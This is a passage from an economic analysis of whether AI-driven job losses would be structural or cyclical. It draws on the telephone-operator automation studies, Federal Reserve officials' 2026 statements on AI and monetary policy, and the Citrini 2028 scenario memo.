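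Yet the share of young women in work did not measurably fall. Among those working, the share employed as operators fell by about 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Newspaper advertisements for typists and waitresses increased by roughly a fifth. These occupations already existed, so job creation does not always depend on the invention of new kinds of work. However, Feigenbaum and Gross could only just rule out a fall in young women's employment as large as the loss of operators' jobs, so a smaller fall remains possible.

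The productivity effect contributed little to the recovery. Mechanical switching saved a caller about 2.4 seconds per call, or less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone, and telephone charges tended to rise after a changeover. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that other employers found work for young women who would otherwise have become operators, which is closer to reinstatement.

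Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next, using family trees to follow the many who had changed their names when they married, and compared them with similar working women from the same neighborhoods. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working if their city had switched to dial. Among all those still working, about one in ten had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the switch. For the older women, the loss appeared as lower labor force participation, as Cook said might happen with AI.

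A census taken every ten years cannot show whether a woman found another job in three months or three years. The best evidence comes from a small survey that the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor published in 1933. A year after losing their jobs, 51 of 78 operators were working, 18 of them for the telephone company again. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less than before. If all 78 had wanted work throughout, about 8 or 9 percent of those still looking found a job each month. That is closer to the slow rate in the third row of the table than to the usual 25 percent. But some of the other 27 may have stopped looking, and the Depression made jobs harder to find.

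In the cities where the Depression was most severe, cutovers were followed by a fall in employment among the next generation of young women. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that total spending influences whether employers find new uses for displaced labor. The finding also strengthens the suspicion that weak demand prolongs a transition.

Workers displaced by AI may have a harder time than the telephone operators did. Young operators changed jobs often, so many would have left soon anyway. AT&T planned each cutover in advance and local newspapers reported the plans, which gave girls still at school time to prepare for other work. And the switch could do only one job, whereas AI can do part of the office work that many women took instead of becoming operators.

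### Slow adoption and the case that new jobs can keep up

If firms adopt a technology over decades, new jobs have that long to appear. Mechanical switching, which connects telephone calls without an operator, dates from 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919. Congress heard in 1940 that full mechanization might be only a few years away, but AT&T did not replace its last local operators until 1978.

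Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, argue that the delay came partly from how AT&T had organized its business around operators. Connecting calls was a narrow task, but the company's equipment, prices, accounts and billing all assumed that operators did it, and AT&T had to change all of these before a machine could take over. Cost also slowed adoption. Manual switching became rapidly more complicated as a network grew, because each new subscriber had to be able to reach every existing one, so the machines paid off first in large cities. In small towns they were not worth buying until the technology improved or the town grew.

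Many uses of AI may resemble this. A program that summarizes documents can fit into an existing job, but one that takes over a whole claims department has to work with the insurer's records, its lawyers and its complaints procedure. While the firm makes these changes, it still needs people who know how the old system works, and it can move clerks to the difficult cases or to checking the software's decisions. At Stanford, Cook reported some evidence of such a delay. Firms were adopting AI at an increasing rate, but many had not yet reorganized work around it, and the vast majority of small businesses in the Federal Reserve's 2025 credit survey said it had not changed their labor costs. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reported that Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, spoke in November of "relatively little displacement" so far and some evidence of AI adding jobs.

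Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that national unemployment will jump suddenly, but individual workers may still lose their jobs abruptly. AT&T took almost 60 years to automate its network nationwide, but it switched many cities over in a single night, and few of its operators moved into other telephone jobs afterwards. Firms that shrink by attrition protect their current staff but leave fewer openings for job seekers, and in the flow calculation slower hiring raises unemployment the most. AI also does not require new switching equipment in each city, so once a large employer has reorganized a department around it, the employer can extend the change to its other offices much faster than AT&T could.

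## Barr and Bostic on joblessness that monetary policy cannot cure

In February 2026, Michael Barr, a fellow Federal Reserve governor, and Raphael Bostic, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, also said that AI might cause unemployment that lower interest rates could not cure. Barr expected the disruption to be fairly short, while Bostic seemed to describe a lasting change.

### Barr's three scenarios

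Barr addressed the New York Association for Business Economics on February 17, a week before Cook spoke in Washington. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), he set out three scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how fast firms adopt it. The speech built on earlier ones, including one in Reykjavik in May 2025.

In the first scenario, AI spreads as fast as earlier general-purpose technologies, or a little faster. Productivity grows at least as strongly as it did around 2000. Some occupations disappear and others emerge, but most people keep their jobs or retrain for new ones, and AI takes over part of the work. Unemployment may rise somewhat for a time because workers lack the skills employers want. As students and workers adjust their training, this mismatch shrinks and real wages rise.

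Barr called the second scenario a "jobless boom". In it, AI improves exponentially and firms adopt it very quickly. AI agents take over professional and service jobs, while robots and self-driving vehicles take over factory and transport work. Start-ups built around AI drive older firms out of business, and layoffs soar. People still find work in a few manual or highly skilled trades, and in jobs where customers prefer a human. Many others become "essentially unemployable", so over time widespread unemployment gives way to lower labor force participation. Output grows enormously, but the country has to rethink its safety net to keep the gains from going mostly to the owners of capital and a few AI "superstars".

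In the third scenario AI stalls because developers run short of training data, electricity or capital. Barr cited an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. Firms may also lose interest if they see no immediate gain in productivity. AI might then become as common as email without being revolutionary, and its modest boost to productivity would fade. The main danger would move from the labor market to the financial system, as it did after the railroad and fiber-optic booms. He considered it a warning sign that some firms now spread the cost of AI chips over five years or more, when chips have historically lost their value over three. But he noted that most companies investing in AI are very profitable, unlike many in the dot-com boom.

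Barr did not assign probabilities or interest rates to the scenarios, but they call for different responses. Unemployment in the first two would be largely structural, though in the jobless boom the unemployment rate could eventually understate the damage. Layoffs after an AI stall would be cyclical, and the FOMC could respond with ordinary rate cuts. An official who refused to cut rates whenever AI had contributed to job losses would therefore make a serious mistake if AI stalled.

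### Why Barr thought gradual adoption fitted the evidence

Barr based much of his case on how little most firms had done with AI so far. In December 2025, 17 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they were using it, as did about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees. A McKinsey survey of mostly large firms put the figure at 88 percent, but it counted any firm that had used AI in at least one part of its business. Most were still experimenting or running pilots.

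Barr's example from inside the Federal Reserve was a project to update hundreds of databases. AI tools halved the time required, and found and fixed 30 percent more problems in testing than earlier projects had. Barr thought many businesses were having similar success. The studies he cited found no substantial effect on total employment, though some found harm to young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

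Barr was more cautious than Cook about crediting AI with a productivity boom. He agreed that productivity had grown quickly for five years, but attributed this to a surge in new businesses and to the pandemic labor shortage, which had led firms to invest in labor-saving technology. AI might also have contributed recently. He cited an estimate that over the next decade AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, which is growth in output that does not come from using more labor or equipment. The upper figure would match the gains from the internet in the late 1990s. But he added that the economy might need AI just to keep productivity growing at its usual pace as the effects of older inventions fade.

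Employers' forecasts also resemble the gradual scenario. Axios' *Fed governor Barr* reported that firms in international surveys expected AI to reduce employment by almost 1 percent over three years. If American employers cut jobs at that rate, the economy would lose roughly half a million of its about 160 million jobs each year. But these surveys would miss part of the jobless boom, because managers are unlikely to forecast that a start-up will put their firms out of business.

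Barr acknowledged that the evidence did not rule out the more extreme scenarios. A jobless boom could also begin with pilot projects at large firms and a few young people struggling to find work. Low adoption in 2025 is good evidence that the boom had not arrived by then, but much weaker evidence about conditions in 2028. His figures predate most of the AI progress of 2026.

### What Barr thought interest rates could do

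Barr distinguished cyclical from structural unemployment more explicitly than Cook did. If AI permanently reduced demand for many kinds of jobs, he said, unemployment could be higher even in a healthy economy. Monetary policy can respond to a downturn but cannot affect "the structural factors that determine the long-run rates of employment." A structural rise in the natural rate of unemployment would require policies from outside the central bank. He warned that policymakers might struggle to tell the two kinds of unemployment apart in real time, especially if AI changed only some parts of the labor market.

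This limit applies most clearly to a lasting rise in unemployment, which Barr did not expect. His base case was disruption that was "relatively short term, even if painful", after which new jobs would appear and real wages would rise. In that case, the natural rate would be high only temporarily, and the FOMC could hold unemployment down in the meantime with a limited increase in inflation, as in the earlier two-year example. Barr did not say whether he would accept that increase.

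Barr's expectation of a short disruption is also hard to reconcile with his doubts about the remedies. He said its extent would depend partly on whether society invested in creating jobs, training workers and connecting them with employers, but he called the historical record of such efforts "not encouraging". Even if the economy adjusts quickly, some workers may take longer to recover. Barr pointed to research finding that people who start their careers in a weak labor market can earn less for years.

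In February he wanted to hold interest rates steady for some time, mainly because inflation was 3 percent and might stay high. He also saw a risk in the job market, where employers were creating almost no jobs and laying off few people, a "delicate balance" that a shock could upset. But he doubted that the AI boom would be a reason to lower rates, partly because he expected it to raise the neutral rate.

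### Bostic's parting argument

Bostic had been president of the Atlanta Fed since June 2017. The Atlanta Fed (2025) had announced that he would retire when his term ended on February 28, 2026. The presidents of all 12 regional Federal Reserve banks take part in FOMC meetings, but only some of them vote at any one time.

Bostic gave his fullest statement on AI and unemployment in an interview published the day Cook spoke in Washington, Reuters' *Bostic says Fed cannot offset possible rise in structural unemployment* (2026). The headline is firmer than the article, which says the Federal Reserve "would not necessarily be able to" offset such a rise. Bostic also spoke conditionally. He said the country could be in a period when "employers don't need as many workers as they did before", which would raise the unemployment rate that officials regard as full employment. A rate that once indicated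 a weak economy might then be normal. If so, he thought officials should "lean into that truth" and set interest rates accordingly, which for him meant few or no further cuts.

Bostic feared that using rate cuts against structural unemployment could leave both of the Federal Reserve's goals "moving in the wrong direction". That is worse than Cook's tradeoff, in which the FOMC would at least get lower unemployment in exchange for higher inflation. In Friedman's account, the gain in jobs fades while the inflation remains, so Cook's tradeoff could come first and the outcome Bostic feared could follow.

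His evidence came largely from employers. Earlier in February, he told Bloomberg that businesses were reluctant to hire entry-level staff because they thought AI could do the work. He gave two other reasons for the turbulence in the labor market. Companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were still shrinking to a normal size, and lower immigration, if permanent, would mean fewer new jobs each month. Neither is a clear reason for unemployment to stay high, because the first should end once firms reach the size they want, and the second reduces both job seekers and jobs. AI is therefore the most likely of the three causes to raise the natural rate for a long time. Bostic said it was hard to make a clear statement about the labor market, and his staff did not expect clear signals from the data until April or May.

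The argument he gave Reuters is also incomplete. For two centuries, firms have needed fewer and fewer workers to produce the same output, but unemployment has not climbed steadily, because customers bought more and other employers hired. For the natural rate to rise, something must also keep displaced workers out of the new jobs, such as a lack of skills or an unwillingness to accept the wages on offer, and Cook's argument depends on the same condition.

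Bostic also said that the FOMC cut rates three times in 2025 in response to weakness in the "niches" of the labor market, including unemployment among recent graduates and African Americans. The committee had treated trouble among graduates as a sign that the labor market might be weakening. His argument implies that cuts would do little for those graduates if AI was keeping them out of work. Weak demand and AI may both have contributed, but he did not say how much he attributed to each.

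### Where the three differ

| | Cook | Barr | Bostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it? | Possible, with early signs among coders and graduates | Serious short-term disruption is possible; the evidence best fits gradual adoption | Possible, with employers already wary of hiring beginners |
| How long would it last? | She did not say | A relatively short time | He did not say, but he called the change structural |
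| What happens to the natural rate? | AI might change it, she said in July 2025 | It could rise if displacement is large and lasting | It could rise because firms need fewer workers |
| What should the Federal Reserve do? | Weigh unemployment against inflation, with other policies perhaps better targeted | Respond to downturns and leave structural unemployment to other policies | Accept a structural change and set rates to suit it |

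Barr and Bostic differ most clearly on how long the change would last, although Bostic never said that it would be permanent. Cook's remarks do not settle the question, because the five to 10 years that Curran reported referred to productivity statistics, not to how long people would be out of work.

None of the three wanted an immediate rate cut in February. Inflation was above target and unemployment was close to the estimated natural rate, so officials with no view on AI could have reached the same decision.

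Their differences would matter more if unemployment rose to 5.5 percent while inflation was back at 2 percent. Bostic's February reasoning implies that he would oppose a cut if he judged the rise structural. Barr would have to decide how much of the rise was structural, and under his base case he could expect that part to shrink within a few years. Cook had left "a role for monetary policy", so she could support a cut and accept some extra inflation. None of them said how large a rise in unemployment would change their minds.

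### Other officials, and Barr later in 2026

Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, had already said in November 2025 that AI was a structural change that monetary policy is not well suited to address, according to investingLive. Like Bostic, she already thought inflation was the bigger problem and was wary of cutting rates much further. The argument about AI supported a policy they both favored for other reasons, though that does not make either of them wrong about AI.

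Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said employers were working out what AI could do for them before deciding whom to hire, Axios reported. Unemployment could rise while they waited, even if job seekers had the right skills. Such a rise would fit neither category well. Some of the delayed hiring would resume once firms had decided, so an official who mistook the pause for structural change would overestimate the natural rate.

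Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, acknowledged in November 2026 that AI could lead to widespread job loss. Rugaber reported that Warsh's staff had begun to evaluate scenarios for AI's effects, much as Barr had been doing in his speeches. By then inflation was rising and many FOMC members were signaling support for further rate increases, so they did not face a choice about whether to cut rates in response to AI unemployment.

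Barr kept to his main conclusions in a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), but changed his emphasis. He still found little evidence of job displacement across the economy, but warned that the harm to people who lose their jobs in such transitions "can be large and persistent". This is compatible with his earlier forecast of a short disruption, since the economy can recover before the people who lost their jobs do, as happened with the older telephone operators. Most of the speech was about inequality. Barr asked whether AI would become cheap and widely available or enrich a few dominant firms, and said the relevant policies, including education, competition and taxes, were outside the Federal Reserve's remit.

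In September he said that AI had not yet materially affected the labor market but that governments and businesses should prepare, as Campbell reported in *Barr* (2026). At Yale in November he repeated his February warning of "serious short-term disruptions" and said that dislocations might be large if the labor market changed quickly, according to Reuters. He also worried that AI could further reduce labor's share of national income, which had fallen to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century. The decline began long before generative AI, so the record low is weak evidence that AI has already replaced many workers.

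## Waller's doubts about job losses and Warsh's hopes for productivity

On the day Cook spoke in Washington, Christopher Waller, another Federal Reserve governor, said that fears about AI and jobs were exaggerated. "AI is a tool. It's not going to replace us as human beings," he told a Boston Fed conference, as Bloomberg (2026) reported. He was answering the Citrini report, not Cook. Kevin Warsh, then Trump's nominee for chairman, argued that AI would let the economy grow faster without inflation, which would leave more room for low interest rates.

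### What Waller called overstated

Waller's prepared remarks, *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve* (2026), were about the central bank's own use of AI. Banking Dive reported him as saying that using it "is not optional" for staff, though people remain accountable for decisions. In comments that Derby reported for Reuters, Waller said AI's implications for workers might be "unsettling", but he did not expect it to leave everyone else "working the drive-through window at McDonald's". He said, "We'll control it, we'll manage the risk."

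Cook had not claimed that AI would replace everyone. In the earlier example with unemployment at 6.3 percent, almost 94 of every 100 people in the labor force still have jobs, and AI could be a useful tool for most of them. Waller had also said on February 23 that AI might be one reason for hiring to stay weak. He clearly expected less damage than the gloomiest forecasts predicted, but he didn't estimate how many jobs AI would eliminate, so it is hard to tell how much he and Cook disagreed.

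### Seven times the capital and the same unemployment rate

Waller had made a fuller argument four months earlier in *Innovation at the Speed of AI* (2025), a speech to a financial technology conference. He disputed Karl Marx's prediction that machines would replace workers until mass unemployment brought down capitalism. Waller said Marx wrongly treated capital and labor as substitutes when they are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. A delivery firm that buys more vans, for example, needs more drivers. The US capital stock, adjusted for inflation, is seven times what it was in 1950, yet unemployment was 4.4 percent in September 1950 and 4.3 percent in August 2025.

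The labor force also grew over those years, from about 62 million to 170 million, so capital per worker rose about two and a half times. Even after adjusting for that growth, the comparison is strong evidence against the idea that more machines mean fewer jobs, but it is a much weaker reply to Cook. She was worried about the transition, and two readings taken 75 years apart cannot show how long displaced workers went without jobs in between.

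Waller conceded that the transition could hurt. "The disruptions come first; the benefits take time," he said, calling this a "time inconsistency", close to the phrase Cook used in Miami. When cars arrived, it was easy to see that saddlemakers would lose their jobs but hard to see that they might make car seats. According to American Banker, he said in the discussion afterwards that AI's speed made this imbalance more pronounced. Retailers were already telling him that they had cut call-center and IT jobs, mostly by not replacing people who left, and some thought they might have to downsize in 2026.

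He also hoped that the speed of change would help. Personal computers took 20 years to become widespread, the internet 12 and smartphones six, and he tended to believe that workers would also adjust to AI faster, "but no one really knows". If firms can adopt AI in two years but a displaced clerk still needs three to qualify as a nurse, faster adoption widens the gap between lost jobs and new ones.

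Waller concluded that policymakers "must let the disruption occur" and trust that the long-run benefits would exceed the short-run costs. He was mainly arguing against regulating AI early, which he thought Europe tended to do. He also wanted to help workers and firms adjust, a position close to Cook's preference for education and workforce policies. He did not discuss whether rate cuts could reduce unemployment caused by AI, so the speech does not contradict her on that point.

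The evidence so far supports Waller's view of the size of the losses. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) judged AI's effects on the labor market to be small and somewhat mixed. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026, when many firms were still using AI lightly or not at all.

### Why AI might not be a complement

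The machines in Waller's history each did a limited range of tasks. Unlike the telephone switch, AI can also do parts of the jobs that displaced workers might try next. In Barr's jobless boom scenario, it would leave them few other jobs to take.

A small model makes the difference clearer. Suppose output depends on machines and on work, and that either people or AI can do the work:

output = √(machines × (people + AI))

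AI is measured by the number of people whose work it can do. Each person earns what one more worker would add to output. The economy starts with 100 people, 100 machines and no AI.

| | Output | Pay per person | People's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Machines double to 200 | 141 | 0.71 | 50% |
| AI does the work of 100 more people | 141 | 0.35 | 25% |
| Both changes together | 200 | 0.50 | 25% |

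Doubling the machines raises pay by 41 percent, which is consistent with Waller's argument. AI that does the work of another 100 people also raises output by 41 percent, but it lowers pay by 29 percent because people now compete with it. If the machines double as well, output doubles but pay only returns to where it started. The model has no unemployment because pay adjusts freely. If people will not work for the lower pay of 0.35, or the minimum wage forbids it, some of them lose their jobs instead.

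The model assumes that AI can stand in for every worker, which no existing AI can do. Stephanie Aliaga of JPMorgan estimated that 72 percent of current tasks were exposed to AI, software and some robotics, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026). Exposed tasks may still need workers, and the other 28 percent could become more valuable if the rest of the work has to wait for them. AI may also create work. When it looks for lumps in X-rays, for example, it can raise false alarms that a radiologist has to check.

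AI can also complement one worker and compete with another. Waller gave the example of a nurse who uses an AI diagnostic tool to do more advanced work, after which the hospital may need fewer hours from the specialist who used to make the diagnosis. Waller accepted that experts would lose some of the extra pay they had earned from their control of knowledge, but thought society would be better off. He may be right, but specialists who have to find new work could still add to unemployment for a while.

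### Warsh's argument for faster growth without inflation

Waller also said in October 2025 that sustained productivity growth above 2 percent would tend to raise living standards without putting pressure on inflation. As a monetary policymaker, he was "hoping that AI delivers". Warsh went further and used the prospect of such growth to argue for rate cuts. He made the argument in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece in November 2025 and repeated it until the Senate confirmed him, according to The Motley Fool's *Will AI Productivity Gains Allow Fed Chair Kevin Warsh to Cut Interest Rates?* Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* reported in February 2026 that he had compared AI to the internet boom, but that many economists were unconvinced.

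Warsh described what economists would call a positive supply shock, an event that lets firms produce more at the same cost. Suppose total spending grows by 5 percent a year. If the economy can produce 2 percent more each year, prices rise by about 3 percent. If AI lets it produce 3 percent more, prices rise by only 2 percent. A central bank that missed the change would keep interest rates too high and needlessly hold back investment and hiring. This is the strongest part of the argument, because Greenspan faced a similar choice in the 1990s and was right to doubt the standard estimates. But it depends on spending growth staying at 5 percent, and a boom in data centers could easily raise that rate.

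If Warsh is right, Cook's tradeoff becomes less severe. In case B of the earlier example, where AI has raised the natural rate of unemployment to 5.8 percent, holding unemployment at 4.3 percent raises inflation from 3 to 3.45 percent. If AI also lowers inflation by half a point, inflation ends up at 2.95 percent, and the FOMC can keep 2.5 million more people in work without raising inflation above where it started. The tradeoff remains, since letting unemployment settle at 5.8 percent would bring inflation down to 2.5 percent. And if people come to expect whatever inflation was last year, AI has to lower inflation by another half point every year to keep it from rising.

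Warsh's argument covers prices but not what happens to people who lose their jobs to AI. Cheaper software saves a displaced programmer money but does not replace the lost job. Cook could accept everything Warsh said about supply and still expect unemployment to rise.

### Questions at Jackson Hole

Warsh took office in May 2026. On August 28, with PCE inflation at 3.7 percent, he gave his first major speech as chairman, *In Our Time* (2026), at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He spoke about AI mostly in questions. He asked whether it would bring a significant, sustained rise in productivity, "And if so, when?" He also asked who would receive the gains, and what AI would mean for workers and for "the employment side of the Fed's mandate".

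Warsh called AI "potentially a new factor of production", meaning a basic input alongside capital and labor. Firms buy it in tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and he asked whether their use would be "complementary or competitive to labor". Waller had treated that question as settled by history. In the model above, pay rises by 41 percent or falls by 29 percent depending on the answer.

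Warsh did not make the case for rate cuts in the speech. He judged the labor market to be at full employment, with unemployment at 4.1 percent, and said that the Federal Reserve's "predominant focus right now should be on prices". He suggested that interest rates might have to rise in the coming months, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chair Warsh signals rate hikes may be needed*. The FOMC raised them in September. Warsh did not say in the published speech whether he had changed his mind about AI and inflation or thought only that the benefits would come too late to help.

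Both supporters and critics of Warsh found the earlier argument in it. The Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed's artificial speed limit on US growth* (2026) praised him for asking whether the economy could now grow faster without inflation. Ethan S. Harris, in *My Warsh decoder ring*, thought Warsh had stopped making an explicit case for cuts but was not ready "to abandon the logic".

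Warsh and Cook differed more directly on the dual mandate. "I do not believe that the Fed's dual mandate works at cross-purposes," he said, while she warned that AI might set the two goals against each other. However, Warsh was speaking about the medium term and Cook about a transition, and neither said how many years they meant. Both views are compatible with Friedman's account of the natural rate, in which the tradeoff between inflation and unemployment is temporary.

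### The task force

Warsh has asked outsiders to study some of his questions. In June he announced five task forces to review how the Federal Reserve makes policy. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) named the leaders of the task force on productivity and jobs: Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Asha Sharma, an executive vice president of Microsoft who runs its Xbox business; and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic. Federal Reserve staff support the group, but it works independently and makes recommendations to the FOMC. Warsh said at Jackson Hole that these recommendations would have no bearing on current interest-rate decisions.

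All three leaders have financial ties to the AI industry. In a *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026), six Democratic US senators asked Warsh to add people without such ties who could speak for workers. Warsh had defended his choices at a press conference in July, saying that he wanted the best experts in the world and a "family fight" among people who disagreed. When Senator Raphael Warnock asked for an alternative viewpoint, Warsh pointed out that one member was an academic, though that member, Jones, was already on leave at Anthropic.

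Harris predicted that the group would tell Warsh that AI could let the economy grow faster without inflation. He called its members "true believers" and saw no need for them to meet. But Andreessen later previewed his part of the report at the task force's conference in San Francisco on November 16, and said that both "utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed", according to Brown (2026), in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*. He argued that technology and media change quickly, while regulation and weak competition slow change in health care, education and housing. AI would therefore destroy fewer jobs than people fear, but productivity might not grow much either.

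If Andreessen is right, Cook's problem and Warsh's opportunity would both be smaller. Slow-changing industries would also keep hiring, so displaced workers could find jobs there if they could get the training. His explanation suits an investor who would like less regulation, though that does not make it false. Other speakers gave reasons to doubt it. The head of Providence, a large hospital system, said AI note-taking saved some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day, in an industry Andreessen had called resistant.

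Max Levchin, who runs the lender Affirm, said that AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of a new feature by 80 percent. By the test Cook had offered at Ohio State, Affirm would have to build five times as many features to keep the same number of engineers busy. Economists at the conference said AI use was so far "wide but shallow". Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reported that they also said white-collar workers might face a "China shock", a reference to the American factory jobs lost to Chinese imports. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) agenda listed executives, economists and university leaders as speakers, but no union representative.

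Warsh has asked all five groups to report by the end of 2026 and has warned that some may be late. The productivity group had not reported by late November. It had not decided how quickly AI would spread, which workers it would affect most, or how interest rates should respond, according to EconoTimes.

### A scenario close to Cook's

Warsh opened the San Francisco conference with three scenarios for AI, which he called illustrations, not forecasts. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quoted them at length. In the best one, AI raises growth for years, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and the country stays close to full employment. Another is the AI investment bust described earlier.

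The remaining scenario is very close to Cook's. Growth stays above its long-run average, but AI replaces some workers instead of helping them, and unemployment rises. Warsh spoke of "substantial labor market disruption", a possibility his earlier argument had left out. He was more cautious about productivity than Cook, who had spoken as if a boom had begun. He said productivity growth "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside."

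Inquisitr paraphrased Warsh as saying that automation and frictions in the labor market could push unemployment above the level consistent with full employment. Economists would normally call that gap slack, but automation and frictions also cause structural unemployment, which would raise the full-employment level. Warsh did not say whether he meant slack or structural unemployment, or what he would do with interest rates. He also left inflation out of the speech, as Rugaber noted, although many of his colleagues blamed data centers for making it worse.

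## The case that lower interest rates would still help

The main economic objection to Cook's conclusion is that much of a rise in unemployment during an AI boom could be slack, although she thought it might not be. When a technology lets firms produce more, customers must buy more to keep everyone in work. If spending grows too slowly, people lose their jobs for lack of orders, and lower interest rates can help them even though AI set off the layoffs.

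No economist appears to have raised this objection against Cook by name. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, cites her speech while modeling a shortage of demand caused by AI. But Chen largely agrees with her, calling monetary policy "necessary but insufficient". The objection comes from older research on technology and employment, and from the dispute over the Citrini report.

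### Strong growth that is still too slow

Potential output is what an economy can produce when it has no slack. Its growth rate is roughly productivity growth plus labor-force growth. If productivity grows by 3.5 percent a year and the labor force by 0.5 percent, potential output grows by about 4 percent. Suppose spending, and therefore actual output, grows by only 3 percent. Most officials would call that strong growth, yet the economy falls about 1 percent further below its potential every year.

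A rule of thumb named after the economist Arthur Okun turns this shortfall into unemployment:

change in unemployment = 0.5 × (potential growth − actual growth)

With these figures, unemployment rises by half a point a year, from 4.3 percent to 6.3 percent after four years, while the natural rate of unemployment does not change. This is case A of the earlier example, in which the whole increase is slack.

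With the same figures, the earlier employment arithmetic would make unemployment rise about twice as fast as Okun's rule does. The rule gives a smaller increase because firms short of orders keep some workers they don't fully need or cut their hours, and some people who lose their jobs stop looking for work. Output per worker then grows by about 3 percent, although the technology would allow 3.5. Weak spending can therefore lead officials to underestimate a productivity boom.

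A rate cut that raised spending growth to 4 percent would keep unemployment at 4.3 percent without adding to inflation, because firms would be using capacity that AI had added. An official who wanted inflation to fall might still prefer to leave that capacity unused, but would then be choosing to accept unemployment that a rate cut could have prevented.

If the FOMC waits four years to act, spending will have to grow faster than potential output to bring unemployment back down. Growth of 6 percent for two years would be enough, but few economies can manage that without shortages somewhere. The balanced-approach rule would also call for a policy rate of about 0.5 percent by then, leaving the FOMC little room for further cuts if spending stayed weak.

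### What happened after earlier improvements in technology

Research on past technology gives the objection some support. In *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle* (1999), Jordi Galí separated the effects of new technology from those of other events by assuming that only technology can permanently change output per hour. In the United States and most of the other large economies he studied, hours worked fell after technology improved.

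Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball reached a similar result with a different method in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (2006). They adjusted American data to remove the rise in measured productivity that occurs when firms work their staff and machines harder without any change in technology. When technology improved, firms at first used less labor and invested less, and output changed little. It took several years for employment and investment to return to normal and for output to rise strongly.

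Rate cuts may still help because firms can be slow to change their prices. Suppose a furniture maker sells 1,000 tables a month and employs 50 people, and new machinery lets 45 people do the same work. If the firm leaves its price alone for a year and orders don't change, it needs five fewer workers. If it lowers the price, or if cheaper credit brings in more customers, it might sell 1,100 tables and keep nearly all 50. A central bank that cuts rates as technology improves can therefore prevent some of the job losses.

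Economists dispute how general Galí's result is. In *What Happens After a Technology Shock?* (2003), Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson found that hours worked rose when they changed how the statistical model treated the trend in hours. Productivity and employment also rose together in the late 1990s, which fits Galí's result poorly.

Basu, Fernald and Kimball found that investment fell after technology improved, but in the AI boom, firms are spending heavily on data centers and chips before most of the productivity gains have arrived. That spending supports demand at a time when we would expect a shortage of it from their results, which favors Cook's argument.

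### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), published on February 22, describes what an extreme shortage might look like. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction". It is written as a memo from June 2028, by which time US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak.

In the memo's scenario, the trouble starts during a boom, with output per hour growing at rates not seen since the 1950s and profits at record highs. Companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. White-collar workers hold half of all jobs and account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending, so the firms that sell to them soon lose sales. Those firms then cut their own staff and buy more AI, and the process repeats. One product manager who earned $180,000 ends up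 driving for Uber for $45,000. Others like her take the same kind of work, which pushes down pay there too.

Citrini called the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but does not reach the people who used to earn wages producing it. Their lost income also threatens lenders, because the $13 trillion mortgage market depends heavily on white-collar pay.

The memo begins much as Cook's warning does, with high productivity, strong growth and rising unemployment. But it ends in a deflationary spiral, in which falling demand pulls prices down. A central bank could then cut rates with little fear of inflation. Citrini wrote that the cause of the slump "was not cyclical", because AI kept improving. But people who are out of work because customers have stopped spending are cyclically unemployed, whatever started the slump.

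Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) reported that the post announcing the essay drew 19 million views in a day. The Dow fell about 800 points on February 23, and the economist Paul Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the essay might have contributed. IBM's shares fell 13 percent that day on vague worries about AI, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. Investors may have feared for particular software companies without expecting 10 percent unemployment, so the sell-off is poor evidence that the essay's economics are right.

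### What the critics answered, and what they left open

Many of the replies disputed the speed of Citrini's scenario. Anil Kashyap, an economist at the University of Chicago, told the Kent Clark Center that it has large organizations responding "way, way more quickly than is plausible". The trading firm Citadel Securities argued in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) that firms usually adopt technology slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the remaining uses become less profitable. Replacing office workers on the scale Citrini described would also require far more computing power. If the price of computing rose above the cost of a worker for some task, a firm would keep the worker.

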